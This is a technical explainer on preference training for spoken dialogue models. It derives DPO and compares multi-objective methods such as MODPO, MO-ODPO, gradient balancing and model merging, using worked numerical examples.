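# Multi-objective direct preference optimisation for spoken dialogue models

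## How spoken dialogue models work and how preference training changes them

A spoken dialogue model is a language model that takes a user's speech as input and replies in speech, usually producing text along the way. Developers first pre-train the model on large amounts of text and audio, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to reproduce example answers token by token. Many now add preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same input, one preferred to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for this stage, was first tested on text, where a reply is a string of words. A spoken reply also has a voice and a start time, and listeners care about those too.

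### From pipelines to end-to-end models

The simplest way to build a talking assistant is to chain three programs: a speech recogniser transcribes the user, a text language model writes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. *WavChat* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls such systems cascaded. It calls a system end-to-end if its core language model can take in and generate representations of speech without using text as an intermediate step.

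A pipeline keeps all the ability of its text model, and that counts for a lot. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, report that open-source end-to-end models still do not consistently beat strong cascaded ones. But each program in the chain has to wait for the one before it, and errors compound from stage to stage, as Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *GLM-4-Voice*, point out. The transcript also drops whatever the voice carried besides words. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user who says that a phone won't turn on and asks what to do. In a cheerful tone, the question may come from someone looking forward to a new phone; in a sad tone, it calls for sympathy and advice about repairs. The transcript is the same in both cases. (The loss is not inevitable. The example comes from a system called E-chat, which the survey itself counts as cascaded, and which feeds a representation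 of the speaker's emotion to the text model.)

End-to-end models represent sound as tokens, much as language models represent text. A speech tokeniser cuts the waveform into short frames and replaces each frame with one or more speech tokens, which are entries from a learned codebook. A decoder turns these tokens back into sound. They are separate from the text tokens in which the model writes its words. GLM-4-Voice, a Chinese and English model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, uses 12.5 frames a second with one speech token per frame. Mimi, the tokeniser of the Moshi model, has the same frame rate but uses eight tokens per frame. According to *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026), which adapts Moshi to Hindi, the first of the eight carries semantic content and the other seven carry acoustic detail.

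The model built by Zeng and colleagues first generates its reply as text, then produces speech from both that text and the user's audio. They acknowledge that working in speech tokens alone would be ideal, but language models have most of their knowledge in text, and recorded speech is scarce compared with the text available online. Most models in this field take a similar approach, though they differ in how they schedule text and speech tokens.

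### Three output designs

The interleaved design alternates between text and speech tokens in a single stream, which avoids the long silence of waiting for the whole text before making any sound. GLM-4-Voice generates 13 text tokens, then 26 speech tokens, and repeats. Zeng and colleagues chose this 1:2 ratio so that the model never has to pronounce words it has not yet generated. The decoder needs ten speech tokens, or 0.8 seconds of audio, to start playing, so the user hears the first sound after the model has generated 23 tokens (13 text and 10 speech).

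Moshi follows the parallel design. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes it as the first open-source dialogue system of this kind that could run in real time. Every 80 milliseconds the model takes in 17 streams: one of its own text, eight of its own audio and eight of the user's audio. According to *RetroThinker* (2026), a large network, the Temporal Transformer, predicts the next text token, and a small one, the Depth Transformer, then predicts the eight audio tokens of the model's own voice. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) reports that most positions in the text stream hold only padding, because the text has to stay aligned with the voice and speech takes many more steps than the words in it.

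Moshi is a full-duplex model, which means it listens while it speaks, so it must also determine when to speak. Full-duplex models are now in everyday use. ChatGPT's voice mode has run on one since July 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced a worldwide release.

The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, introduced the thinker–talker design, which divides the work between two connected networks. The Thinker takes in the user's audio and generates the text of the reply. The Talker receives that text as it is generated, together with the Thinker's internal representations, and produces speech tokens. The representations give clues to a sentence's tone before the Thinker has finished it. The Talker also needs the exact text tokens to pronounce, because words that sound quite different can have very similar representations.

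These designs now overlap. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a Talker that itself interleaves text and speech tokens, a change the Qwen Team made because mismatched token rates had led to skipped words and wrong pronunciations. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes the team's next generation, which keeps the two-part architecture. During preference training, a developer can train a Talker on preference pairs about the voice without changing the Thinker's weights. In an interleaved model such as GLM-4-Voice, one set of weights produces both text and speech tokens, so a change meant for the words can also alter the voice.

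### The probability of a spoken reply

SFT and DPO both work on the probability that a model assigns to a reply. Write $x$ for the input (the user's speech and the conversation so far), $y$ for the reply, $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability of $y$ given $x$. A language model produces a reply one token at a time, so this probability is a product of token probabilities, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and Chen and colleagues sort the terms of that sum by token type:

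$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y^T_i \mid c^T_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(y^S_j \mid c^S_j)$$

Here $y^T_i$ is the $i$-th of $L$ text tokens and $y^S_j$ is the $j$-th of $M$ speech tokens. The contexts $c^T_i$ and $c^S_j$ are what the model conditions on when predicting those tokens, and they depend on its design. An interleaved model conditions on everything earlier in the stream, while a Talker's context includes the Thinker's output. The split holds for all three designs.

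$M$ is usually far larger than $L$. At 150 words a minute, a ten-second reply contains 25 words, or perhaps 35 text tokens. GLM-4-Voice needs 125 speech tokens for the same reply, and Moshi needs 1,000. If training raises the log-probability of each of Moshi's speech tokens by only 0.01, the total rises by 10. The log-probability of each of the 35 text tokens would have to rise by nearly 0.3 to match that. Small changes across many speech tokens can therefore change the score for the whole reply substantially. However, token counts alone do not determine how strongly training affects each type of token, and Chen and colleagues measured stronger preference gradients on the text side.

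For models that settle their text before they speak, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, write the same split as two steps:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \approx \log P_\theta(s \mid x) + \log P_\theta(y \mid x, s)$$

where $s$ is the text of the reply. The first term covers the choice of words and the second the way the model voices them. The equality is approximate because more than one text could in theory lead to the same audio, and the formula counts only the text that the model wrote. The two-step form has a useful consequence. If two replies have identical words, the first term is the same for both, and any comparison between them depends on the voice alone. Developers can also restrict a comparison by hand, adding up log-probabilities over the text tokens only or over the speech tokens only.

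The log-probability of a reply is slightly more complicated to compute for a full-duplex model, because the model produces its reply in short blocks while more of the user's speech comes in. Arora and colleagues compute the log-probability of each block, given everything heard and said up to then, and add these values together. The total can then be used to train the model on judgements about whole replies.

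### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT raises the probability of example replies. With $\mathcal{D}_{\text{sup}}$ for the set of examples and $y^\star$ for an example reply to input $x$, the loss that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^\star)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{sup}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y^\star|} \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the examples, $y^\star_t$ the $t$-th token of the example, whatever its type, and $y^\star_{<t}$ the tokens before it. At every position, the model is given the correct earlier tokens, and the loss is higher the less probability it assigns to the correct next token. Each token therefore provides its own training signal. Chen and colleagues describe SFT as typically the most stable of the objectives they compare.

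The loss has no term for a bad answer. It treats each example as right in every respect, including delivery, but spoken examples often fall short of that. Zeng and colleagues, for example, derived most of their training dialogues from text, shortened the long answers, removed code and mathematics, and synthesised the speech. A model that reproduced such data perfectly would sound like the synthesiser. The examples also do not show which of two plausible replies a listener would prefer.

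### Direct preference optimisation

Preference pairs supply that comparison. Each pair consists of an input $x$, a chosen reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). Before DPO, developers usually used such pairs in two steps. They first trained a reward model, which gives any reply a score $r(x,y)$, and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce replies that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that training with a single loss on the pairs can reach the same optimum.

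They start from the goal of the older method:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the replies that the model $\pi$ produces for inputs from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second is a penalty for diverging from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the replies of $\pi$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift to replies unlike those the reward model was trained to score, or produce only a few high-scoring ones.

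This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to one. For any given $x$, the goal above then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi \| \pi^*]$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best model is the reference model with each reply reweighted by its reward.

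Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it runs over every reply the model could possibly give. Rafailov and colleagues get rid of it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choices between two options. It puts the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference of the two rewards matters, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing but log-probabilities. Put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and write $h_\theta(x,y)$ for the log-ratio $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which measures how much more or less likely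 a reply has become than it was under the reference model. Making the recorded preferences as probable as possible then gives the DPO loss, which for a single pair is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

Training minimises the average of this quantity over all the preference pairs.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. After some training, the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is +2 for the chosen reply and −3 for the rejected one, so the model is now more likely than the reference to give the chosen reply and less likely to give the rejected one. The difference is 5, and the scaled margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The implied probability that a judge prefers the chosen reply is $\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.62, and the loss is $-\log 0.62$, about 0.47. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero,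 the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrong the model still is. In the example, the weight is $(1 - 0.62)\beta = 0.38\beta$. If the model had ranked the rejected reply higher by the same margin, the weight would be $0.62\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

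The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 give the same loss of 0.47 as +2 and −3, although the −1 means that the chosen reply has become less likely than it was under the reference model. In a spoken dialogue model, each log-ratio is a sum over text tokens and speech tokens, so the difference of 5 might consist of +7 from the text and −2 from the speech. The loss would still be 0.47, even though the speech tokens had moved towards the rejected recording.

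Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on text models of up to 6 billion parameters. It did at least as well as the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. DPO needs no separate reward model and no new replies during training, whereas online reinforcement learning, usually with GRPO in this field, scores new replies as the model produces them. DPO takes less compute, but it learns only from the collected pairs, including any bias of the people or models that judged them.

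The Qwen Team applied DPO to the Talker, the part of the model that generates speech. In Qwen2.5-Omni, DPO was the second of the Talker's three training stages and was meant to make its speech more stable. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the team trained the Talker on preference pairs in several languages, built from human annotations, while the Thinker was trained with distillation and reinforcement learning.

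### What the preferences are about

An objective is one quality that developers want training to improve. Five recur in work on spoken dialogue.

Robustness means giving an equally good answer when the speech is noisy, accented, hesitant or interrupted. Because it concerns the input, the natural test is to compare replies to clean and degraded versions of the same request. Even when the speech is clean, models answer spoken questions less well than written ones. The Qwen Team found a substantial gap between Qwen3.5-Omni's answers to the same questions in speech and in writing, and *Qwen3.8-Omni* still lists spoken queries as harder.

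Instruction-following means doing what the user asked, within the limits the user set. In speech those limits can apply to the voice, as when someone asks the model to talk more slowly. Empathy means responding to how the user feels, through the words, the tone of voice or both.

Sound quality covers how natural and intelligible the speech is. Chen and colleagues had people rate it from 1 to 5 from the audio alone, ignoring whether the answer was correct. A separate rating of the content used only the transcript. Their acoustic scale covers clarity, fluency, pronunciation, pacing and whether the emotion suits the context, so its scores also reflect some of what others would call empathy.

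Timing means waiting while the user thinks, stopping when interrupted, and answering without a long gap. In earlier voice assistants, a small separate program called the turn detector estimated when the user had finished speaking. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that an early estimate cuts the user off and a late one makes the reply sluggish. Preference training of the language model could not correct these estimates, because the detector made them before the model started work. In a full-duplex model, timing is part of the output. Moshi, for example, will start a reply if an engineer inserts a single end-of-padding token into its text stream.

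These objectives can conflict over a single reply. For example, a user might say in a shaking voice, "My mother's funeral is in Leeds tomorrow. Just tell me which train gets me there by ten." One reply is "The 7.15, which arrives at 9.32", and another is "I'm so sorry about your mother. The 7.15 will get you there at 9.32, and I can look up trains home as well if that would help." A judge of instruction-following would pick the first because the user asked only for the train, while a judge of empathy would probably pick the second. The short answer, spoken gently, might satisfy both, but only if the candidates include such a recording. The DPO loss requires one winner for each pair, so the labeller has to prioritise one goal or have a rule for weighing the two.

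## Combining several objectives in one DPO loss

A developer with several objectives must decide how to trade them off, whether in the data, the loss, the gradients or the parameters of finished models. The running example here is the request for a train to a funeral. Reply A gives only the train time, and reply B adds condolences. Reply A is preferred under the instruction-following labels and reply B under the empathy labels. The log-ratio gap $\Delta$ is the log-ratio of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one. When the labels conflict, $\Delta$ is the log-ratio of A minus that of B.

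### Pooling the pairs

The simplest method puts the preference pairs for all objectives into one dataset and minimises the ordinary DPO loss. It needs no scores or reward models, and each pair needs a label for only one objective. In one spoken dialogue experiment, researchers used it to train a single speech model on four preference sets at once.

No weights appear in the formula, but the make-up of the dataset sets them. Suppose the pool contains many labels on A and B, three quarters of them in favour of A. With $u = \beta\Delta$, the average loss on this pair is

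$$-\tfrac{3}{4}\log\sigma(u) - \tfrac{1}{4}\log\sigma(-u)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u) - \tfrac{3}{4}$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(u) = \tfrac{3}{4}$, or $u = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the gap $\Delta$ is about 11. A ten-second reply from GLM-4-Voice has 125 speech tokens, so the gap averages less than 0.1 per token.

The optimum would be the same if annotators had judged a single objective and split three to one. It would also be the same if the annotators for each objective were unanimous and the developer had collected three instruction-following labels for every empathy label. Doubling the empathy labels would then change the split to three to two and lower the optimum to $\ln 1.5$, about 0.4, without any change in the annotators' opinions of the two replies.

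Datasets for different objectives often share no pairs, but the objectives can still conflict because they update the same model parameters. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, point out that mixing two such datasets amounts to minimising a weighted sum of two DPO losses, with the sampling ratio as the weight. They started from a Llama 3 text model that gave harmless answers 46.7% of the time. DPO on safety data alone raised this to 90.4% but lowered the helpfulness win rate from 50% to 35.9%. DPO on helpfulness data alone raised the win rate to 68.3% and cut harmless answers to 30.0%. Training on both kinds of data together, with pairs chosen from 16 sampled replies per prompt, gave 99.5% harmless answers and a win rate of 54.4%.

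Sampling 64 replies per prompt instead of 16 made almost no difference. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, because over 30% of the replies to pure safety prompts got the lowest helpfulness score however many they sampled. When they rewrote prompts to call for both safety and helpfulness, the average reward rose by 4.6%. Spoken data could have the same problem. For example, a model could learn little about combining accuracy with sympathy from cheerful callers asking for train times.

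### Weighting one loss per objective

A developer who keeps the datasets separate can choose the weights openly. With $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the average DPO loss on the pairs of objective $i$, training minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta), \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

This removes the effect of dataset size, but the result still depends on vote shares and only weakly reflects how strongly each objective favours its winner. Suppose annotators judging instruction-following prefer A three times in four, while annotators judging empathy prefer B 99 times in 100. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted share of votes for A is $0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.528$, so the optimum, $\beta\Delta = 0.11$, slightly favours A.

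Under the Bradley–Terry model, the three-to-one split in these votes implies a reward difference of $\ln 3$, or 1.1, and the 99-to-one split implies $\ln 99$, or 4.6. Weighting these differences gives $0.7 \times 1.1 - 0.3 \times 4.6 = -0.61$, which favours B. The same weights can therefore pick different winners depending on whether they multiply losses or rewards. Someone who thinks of the weights as an exchange rate between empathy and obedience should apply them to the rewards.

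### Ranking replies by a weighted total

If every reply has a score for every objective, the developer can weight the objectives before training starts. Each reply gets a total $s(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$, where $s_k$ is its score on objective $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that objective. The reply with the higher total is the chosen reply, and training uses the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose a judge gives response A 5 for instruction-following and 2 for empathy, and gives response B 3 and 5. With equal weights, B wins by 4 to 3.5. With a weight of 0.7 on instruction-following, A wins by 4.1 to 3.6. The winner changes at a weight of 0.6, and every weight above that produces the same label, whether it is 0.61 or 0.95. The label also discards the size of the lead, so a near-tie trains the model just like a clear win. Since the pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the implicit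 reward gap between A and B widens, with no finite optimum like $\ln 3$.

If one objective is scored from 1 to 5 and another from 0 to 100, the second will determine the preferred response in nearly every pair unless the developer rescales it.

### MODPO

Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO) puts the weights on the rewards and keeps the sizes of the differences. It needs preference pairs for one objective, $k$, and a reward model for each of the others. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, derive it by applying the DPO argument to a weighted total of rewards. The best model for that total satisfies

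$$\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y) = \beta\, h(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $h$ is the log-ratio to the reference model. The pairs carry information about $r_k$ only, so Zhou and colleagues solve for $r_k$ and take the difference between the chosen and the rejected reply, which again cancels $Z(x)$. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss for one pair:

$$\ell_{\text{MODPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta\Delta - \sum_{i\neq k} w_i\big(r_i(x,y_w) - r_i(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\right)$$

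The subtracted part, divided by $w_k$, is the margin. With a single objective and $w_k = 1$, the margin is zero and the formula is plain DPO.

Suppose the instruction-following pairs have a weight of 0.7 and an empathy reward has a weight of 0.3. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the current log-ratio gap $\Delta$ is 5, then $\beta\Delta = 0.5$. If the chosen reply is one point more empathetic than the rejected one, the term inside the sigmoid is $(0.5 - 0.3)/0.7$, about 0.29. If it is one point less empathetic, as A is in the funeral example, the term is $(0.5 + 0.3)/0.7$, about 1.14.

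The loss subtracts the margin because the log-ratio gap represents the total preference across both objectives. This makes the term smaller when the chosen reply is better on both. When empathy also favours the chosen reply, it accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5 gap, leaving 0.2 for the preference for following instructions. The loss is therefore higher (0.56, against 0.28 when empathy favours the rejected reply), and training pushes harder to widen the gap. The code that Zhou and colleagues published subtracts the margin in the same place.

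Suppose the instruction-following labels split three to one, so the term should settle at 1.1. If the chosen reply is one point more empathetic, $\beta\Delta$ must reach $0.7 \times 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.07$, which requires a gap of nearly 11. If it is one point less empathetic, the target is 0.47, and the current gap of 5 is slightly too wide. If it is three points less empathetic, the target falls to −0.13, and a fully trained model would favour the reply rejected for instruction-following.

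The formula assumes that one point of empathy equals one unit of the reward behind the pairs, which Bradley–Terry measures in log-odds. A reward model with a wider scale would outweigh the labels. A small $w_k$ has a similar effect. With weights of 0.1 for instruction-following and 0.9 for empathy, a one-point difference in empathy changes the term by 9, and so does a one-point error in the reward model's score. MODPO can even run without informative pairs. Zhou and colleagues show that random labels add a dummy objective that doesn't affect the optimum, so only the reward models guide training.

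"Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment" tests multi-objective DPO (MODPO) on text models with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, on harmlessness and helpfulness, two existing reward models labelled the preferences in place of people, so the true rewards were known. MODPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on the weighted reward, and better than either weighted DPO losses or merged models. The paper's tentative explanation is that a weighted loss suffers from learning two objectives at once from separate, noisy labels. A MODPO run took 4.0 GPU hours, against 13.8 for reinforcement learning; on a question-answering task, the two methods took 9.4 and 34.0 hours. Automatic evaluators did all the scoring, the experiments covered at most three objectives, and none involved multi-turn dialogue. Each new set of objective weights requires a new training run.

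### What fixed weights can reach

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates, or the set of trade-offs those models represent. Linear scalarisation combines objectives by adding them up with fixed weights. All the methods so far use it, whether they combine votes, scores or rewards.

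The best model for any set of positive weights lies on the Pareto front, since a model that dominated it would have a higher weighted total. But a model can be on the front without being the best for any weights. For example, suppose three models have average scores for instruction-following and empathy of (9, 2), (2, 9) and (5, 5). None dominates another. Equal weights give the balanced model 5 and the other two 5.5 each, and any other weights give one of those two an even higher score, so no weights select (5, 5). The front bends inwards at that point, and linear scalarisation misses such non-convex parts of a Pareto front.

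Averaging each objective over a test set can hide lopsided replies. A system that chose between the two lopsided models with equal probability would average 5.5 on both objectives and beat the balanced model, yet every caller would get either a curt reply or an unhelpful one.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a synthetic example to compare several ways of preparing data for ordinary DPO. Models trained on one objective's pairs did not account for the other objective. Models trained only on pairs where the objectives agreed had no examples of conflict, and models trained on a combined reward favoured one particular weighting. All of them missed large parts of the Pareto front.

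### One model for many weights

With MODPO, a developer who wants eleven settings between "all instruction-following" and "all empathy" has to train eleven models. Multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO) trains one model that takes the weights as part of its input. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, describe a training step as follows:

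1. Draw a random set of weights, rounded to one decimal place.
2. Write the weights into the prompt, for example helpfulness 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2.
3. Let the current model produce two replies to that prompt.
4. Score both replies with one reward model per objective. The reward models see only the original prompt.
5. Label the reply with the higher weighted total as chosen, and take a DPO step.

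This method ranks replies by a weighted total of their reward scores, with weights that change during training. It is more complex than standard DPO because it needs a reward model for every objective and new replies at every training step.

Gupta and colleagues trained PaLM 2 text models on two tasks with conflicting objectives: giving answers that are both helpful and harmless, and writing summaries that are both comprehensive and strictly factual. By the reward models' scores, MO-ODPO dominated every steerable alternative except merged online-DPO models, which scored higher on each objective alone but balanced the two less well. The same reward models had guided training, so the team also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 replies. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than those of the other methods.

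Its weakness is that the results depend on how the random weights are distributed. On the helpful–harmless task, a model trained mostly on extreme weights could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, a model trained mostly on balanced weights gave much the same trade-off whichever one the prompt specified. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found a similar dependence with other objectives. Balanced weights were adequate for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the front collapsed for humour and helpfulness until they drew more extreme ones. Their remedy, MAESTRO, uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO and shifts the distribution during training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst.

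COS-DPO, by Ren, Xiao and colleagues, also conditions a DPO model on the objective weights. It uses datasets labelled for the different objectives and covers the Pareto front in a single training run.

### Balancing the gradients

Gradient balancing changes how each training step combines the separate DPO losses but leaves the losses themselves unchanged. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_i$ points in the direction that increases loss $i$ fastest. A small step along $-v$, for some vector $v$, lowers loss $i$ if $\nabla\mathcal{L}_i \cdot v$ is positive and raises it if the product is negative.

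Suppose the model had only two parameters, with a gradient of (4, 0) for instruction-following and (−1, 1) for empathy. Equal weights give the average (1.5, 0.5). Its product with the first gradient is 6 and with the second −1, so the step improves instruction-following and makes empathy worse. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead looks for the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

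$$\min_{c_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i c_i = 1}\ \Big\| \sum_i c_i \nabla\mathcal{L}_i \Big\|$$

Here the coefficients are 3/13 and 10/13, and the vector is about (0.15, 0.77). Its dot product with each gradient is 0.62, so both losses fall at the same rate. If the shortest vector has length zero, no direction improves every objective at once, and the model is at a Pareto-critical point. Every model on the Pareto front is at such a point.

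MGDA gives most weight to small gradients, and a gradient may be small because its objective is nearly solved. Training can then stall while another objective is still far from its optimum. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) therefore computes the coefficients from $\nabla\mathcal{L}_i/\mathcal{L}_i$ and applies them to the original gradients. The ratio of loss to gradient length roughly estimates the distance to the optimum, so objectives further from their optimum get more weight. On a toy problem with two parameters, this method reached the shared optimum in 265 steps. Equal weights took 1,201 steps, and the original MGDA never reached it.

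At the start of DPO, every loss is 0.69, so both versions give the same direction. Once the losses differ, the change means that the step is no longer the shortest vector for either set of gradients, and there is no longer a guarantee that no loss will rise.

For a test on language models, Vári-Kakas and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a text dataset in which each prompt has four replies with scores on four objectives. They trained Gemma-2-2b-it, which has 2.6 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o compare its replies with the best replies in the dataset. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points.

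| Method | Instruction-following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| DPO on summed scores | 4.7 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 11.1 |
| Equal loss weights | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 |

Summing the scores before forming preference pairs improved only honesty. Equal loss weights improved all four objectives slightly, and MGDA-Decoupled scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher than equal weights. In a separate judgement of overall quality, only MGDA-Decoupled made a statistically significant gain over the starting model, of 2.3 points. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, every method made a significant gain, and MGDA-Decoupled again had the largest overall gain, at 4.7 points.

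These differences are small, but the test was mild because the four objectives often agree and all the pairs come from the same replies. Vári-Kakas and colleagues also used a high $\beta$ of 0.5, which pulls all the gradients towards the reference model, making them more alike. They expect larger benefits where objectives oppose each other.

MGDA and its variants also don't let the user specify a trade-off. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, start each step from the gradient of the user's weighted loss and add a correction that helps the objective doing worst. The correction can give too much weight to an objective the user cares little about, so they cap each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user chose. They prove that, for smooth losses and a small enough step size, any point to which training converges is Pareto-critical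 and a critical point of the weighted loss. In their tests on summarisation and safety, with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 text models, the method gave better trade-offs than earlier methods.

### Merging separately trained models

Merging postpones the choice of weights until training is over. The developer trains one model per objective from the same starting point and then averages their parameters:

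$$\theta(w) = \sum_m w_m\, \theta^{(m)}$$

Each training run is ordinary DPO, and changing the objective weights only requires averaging the parameters again. But no run minimises a loss for the merged model. Its quality depends on the assumption that averaging parameters also averages behaviour, and each specialist may perform poorly on every objective it was not trained for. Gupta and colleagues give this as the reason their merged models balanced the objectives poorly.

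Merging can work better between models that are already close. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained MODPO text models for helpfulness and harmlessness at six weights. For weights in between, they tested how closely the nearest trained model, or a merge of the two neighbouring models, matched a model trained directly at that weight. The merged models' scores differed from the direct models' by an average of 1.11 points for helpfulness and 1.18 for harmlessness, compared with 1.06 and 2.32 for the nearest trained models. Merging was closer overall, but at a weight of 0.9 its helpfulness score was far off. Each model was trained only once, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

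### Predicting which objectives conflict

These methods are unnecessary if two objectives improve together. Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether a developer can predict this in advance from two easy measurements. The conflict rate is the share of pairs on which the two objectives prefer different replies. The score correlation measures whether the SFT model's replies that score higher on one objective also score higher on the other. They then trained MODPO models at several weights, with helpfulness always as the first objective, and checked whether both scores rose above those of the SFT model.

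| Second objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer (human labels)* | | | |
| Correctness | 0.98 | 3% | all |
| Coherence | 0.91 | 7% | all |
| Complexity | 0.10 | 20% | two of five |
| Longer answers | −0.16 | 23% | only 0.9 |
| Shorter answers | 0.16 | 77% | none |
| *UltraFeedback (GPT-4 labels)* | | | |
| Honesty | 0.85 | 18% | none |
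| Instruction-following | 0.88 | 16% | none |
| Truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | none |

On HelpSteer, the measurements correctly predicted the training results. Helpfulness conflicted with brevity, which matters for voice assistants because people can't skim a spoken answer. On UltraFeedback, the measurements predicted that the objectives would be compatible, but in training they were not.

The trained UltraFeedback models had started to repeat the same phrases in answers of up to about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition at generation time, both objectives' scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, on a scale where typical scores in the HelpSteer runs were 0.6 to 0.7. The conflict therefore came at least partly from how the models generated text. Tsoi and Dönmez can't tell whether the replies improved or the reward model just gives repetitive text lower scores. In the Gemma results above,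 equal loss weights improved all four objectives on the same dataset, which also suggests that these objectives are compatible. However, that experiment used a different loss, a different judge and a higher $\beta$, so the results are only loosely comparable.

For spoken dialogue, the conflict rate is the easier of the two to copy. A developer with empathy and instruction-following labels on the same few hundred pairs can count the pairs where the labels disagree before choosing a method.

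### From text to speech

Pooling has been tried on spoken dialogue, but the papers on MODPO, MO-ODPO and MGDA-Decoupled report tests only on written replies, and the merging experiments also used only written replies.

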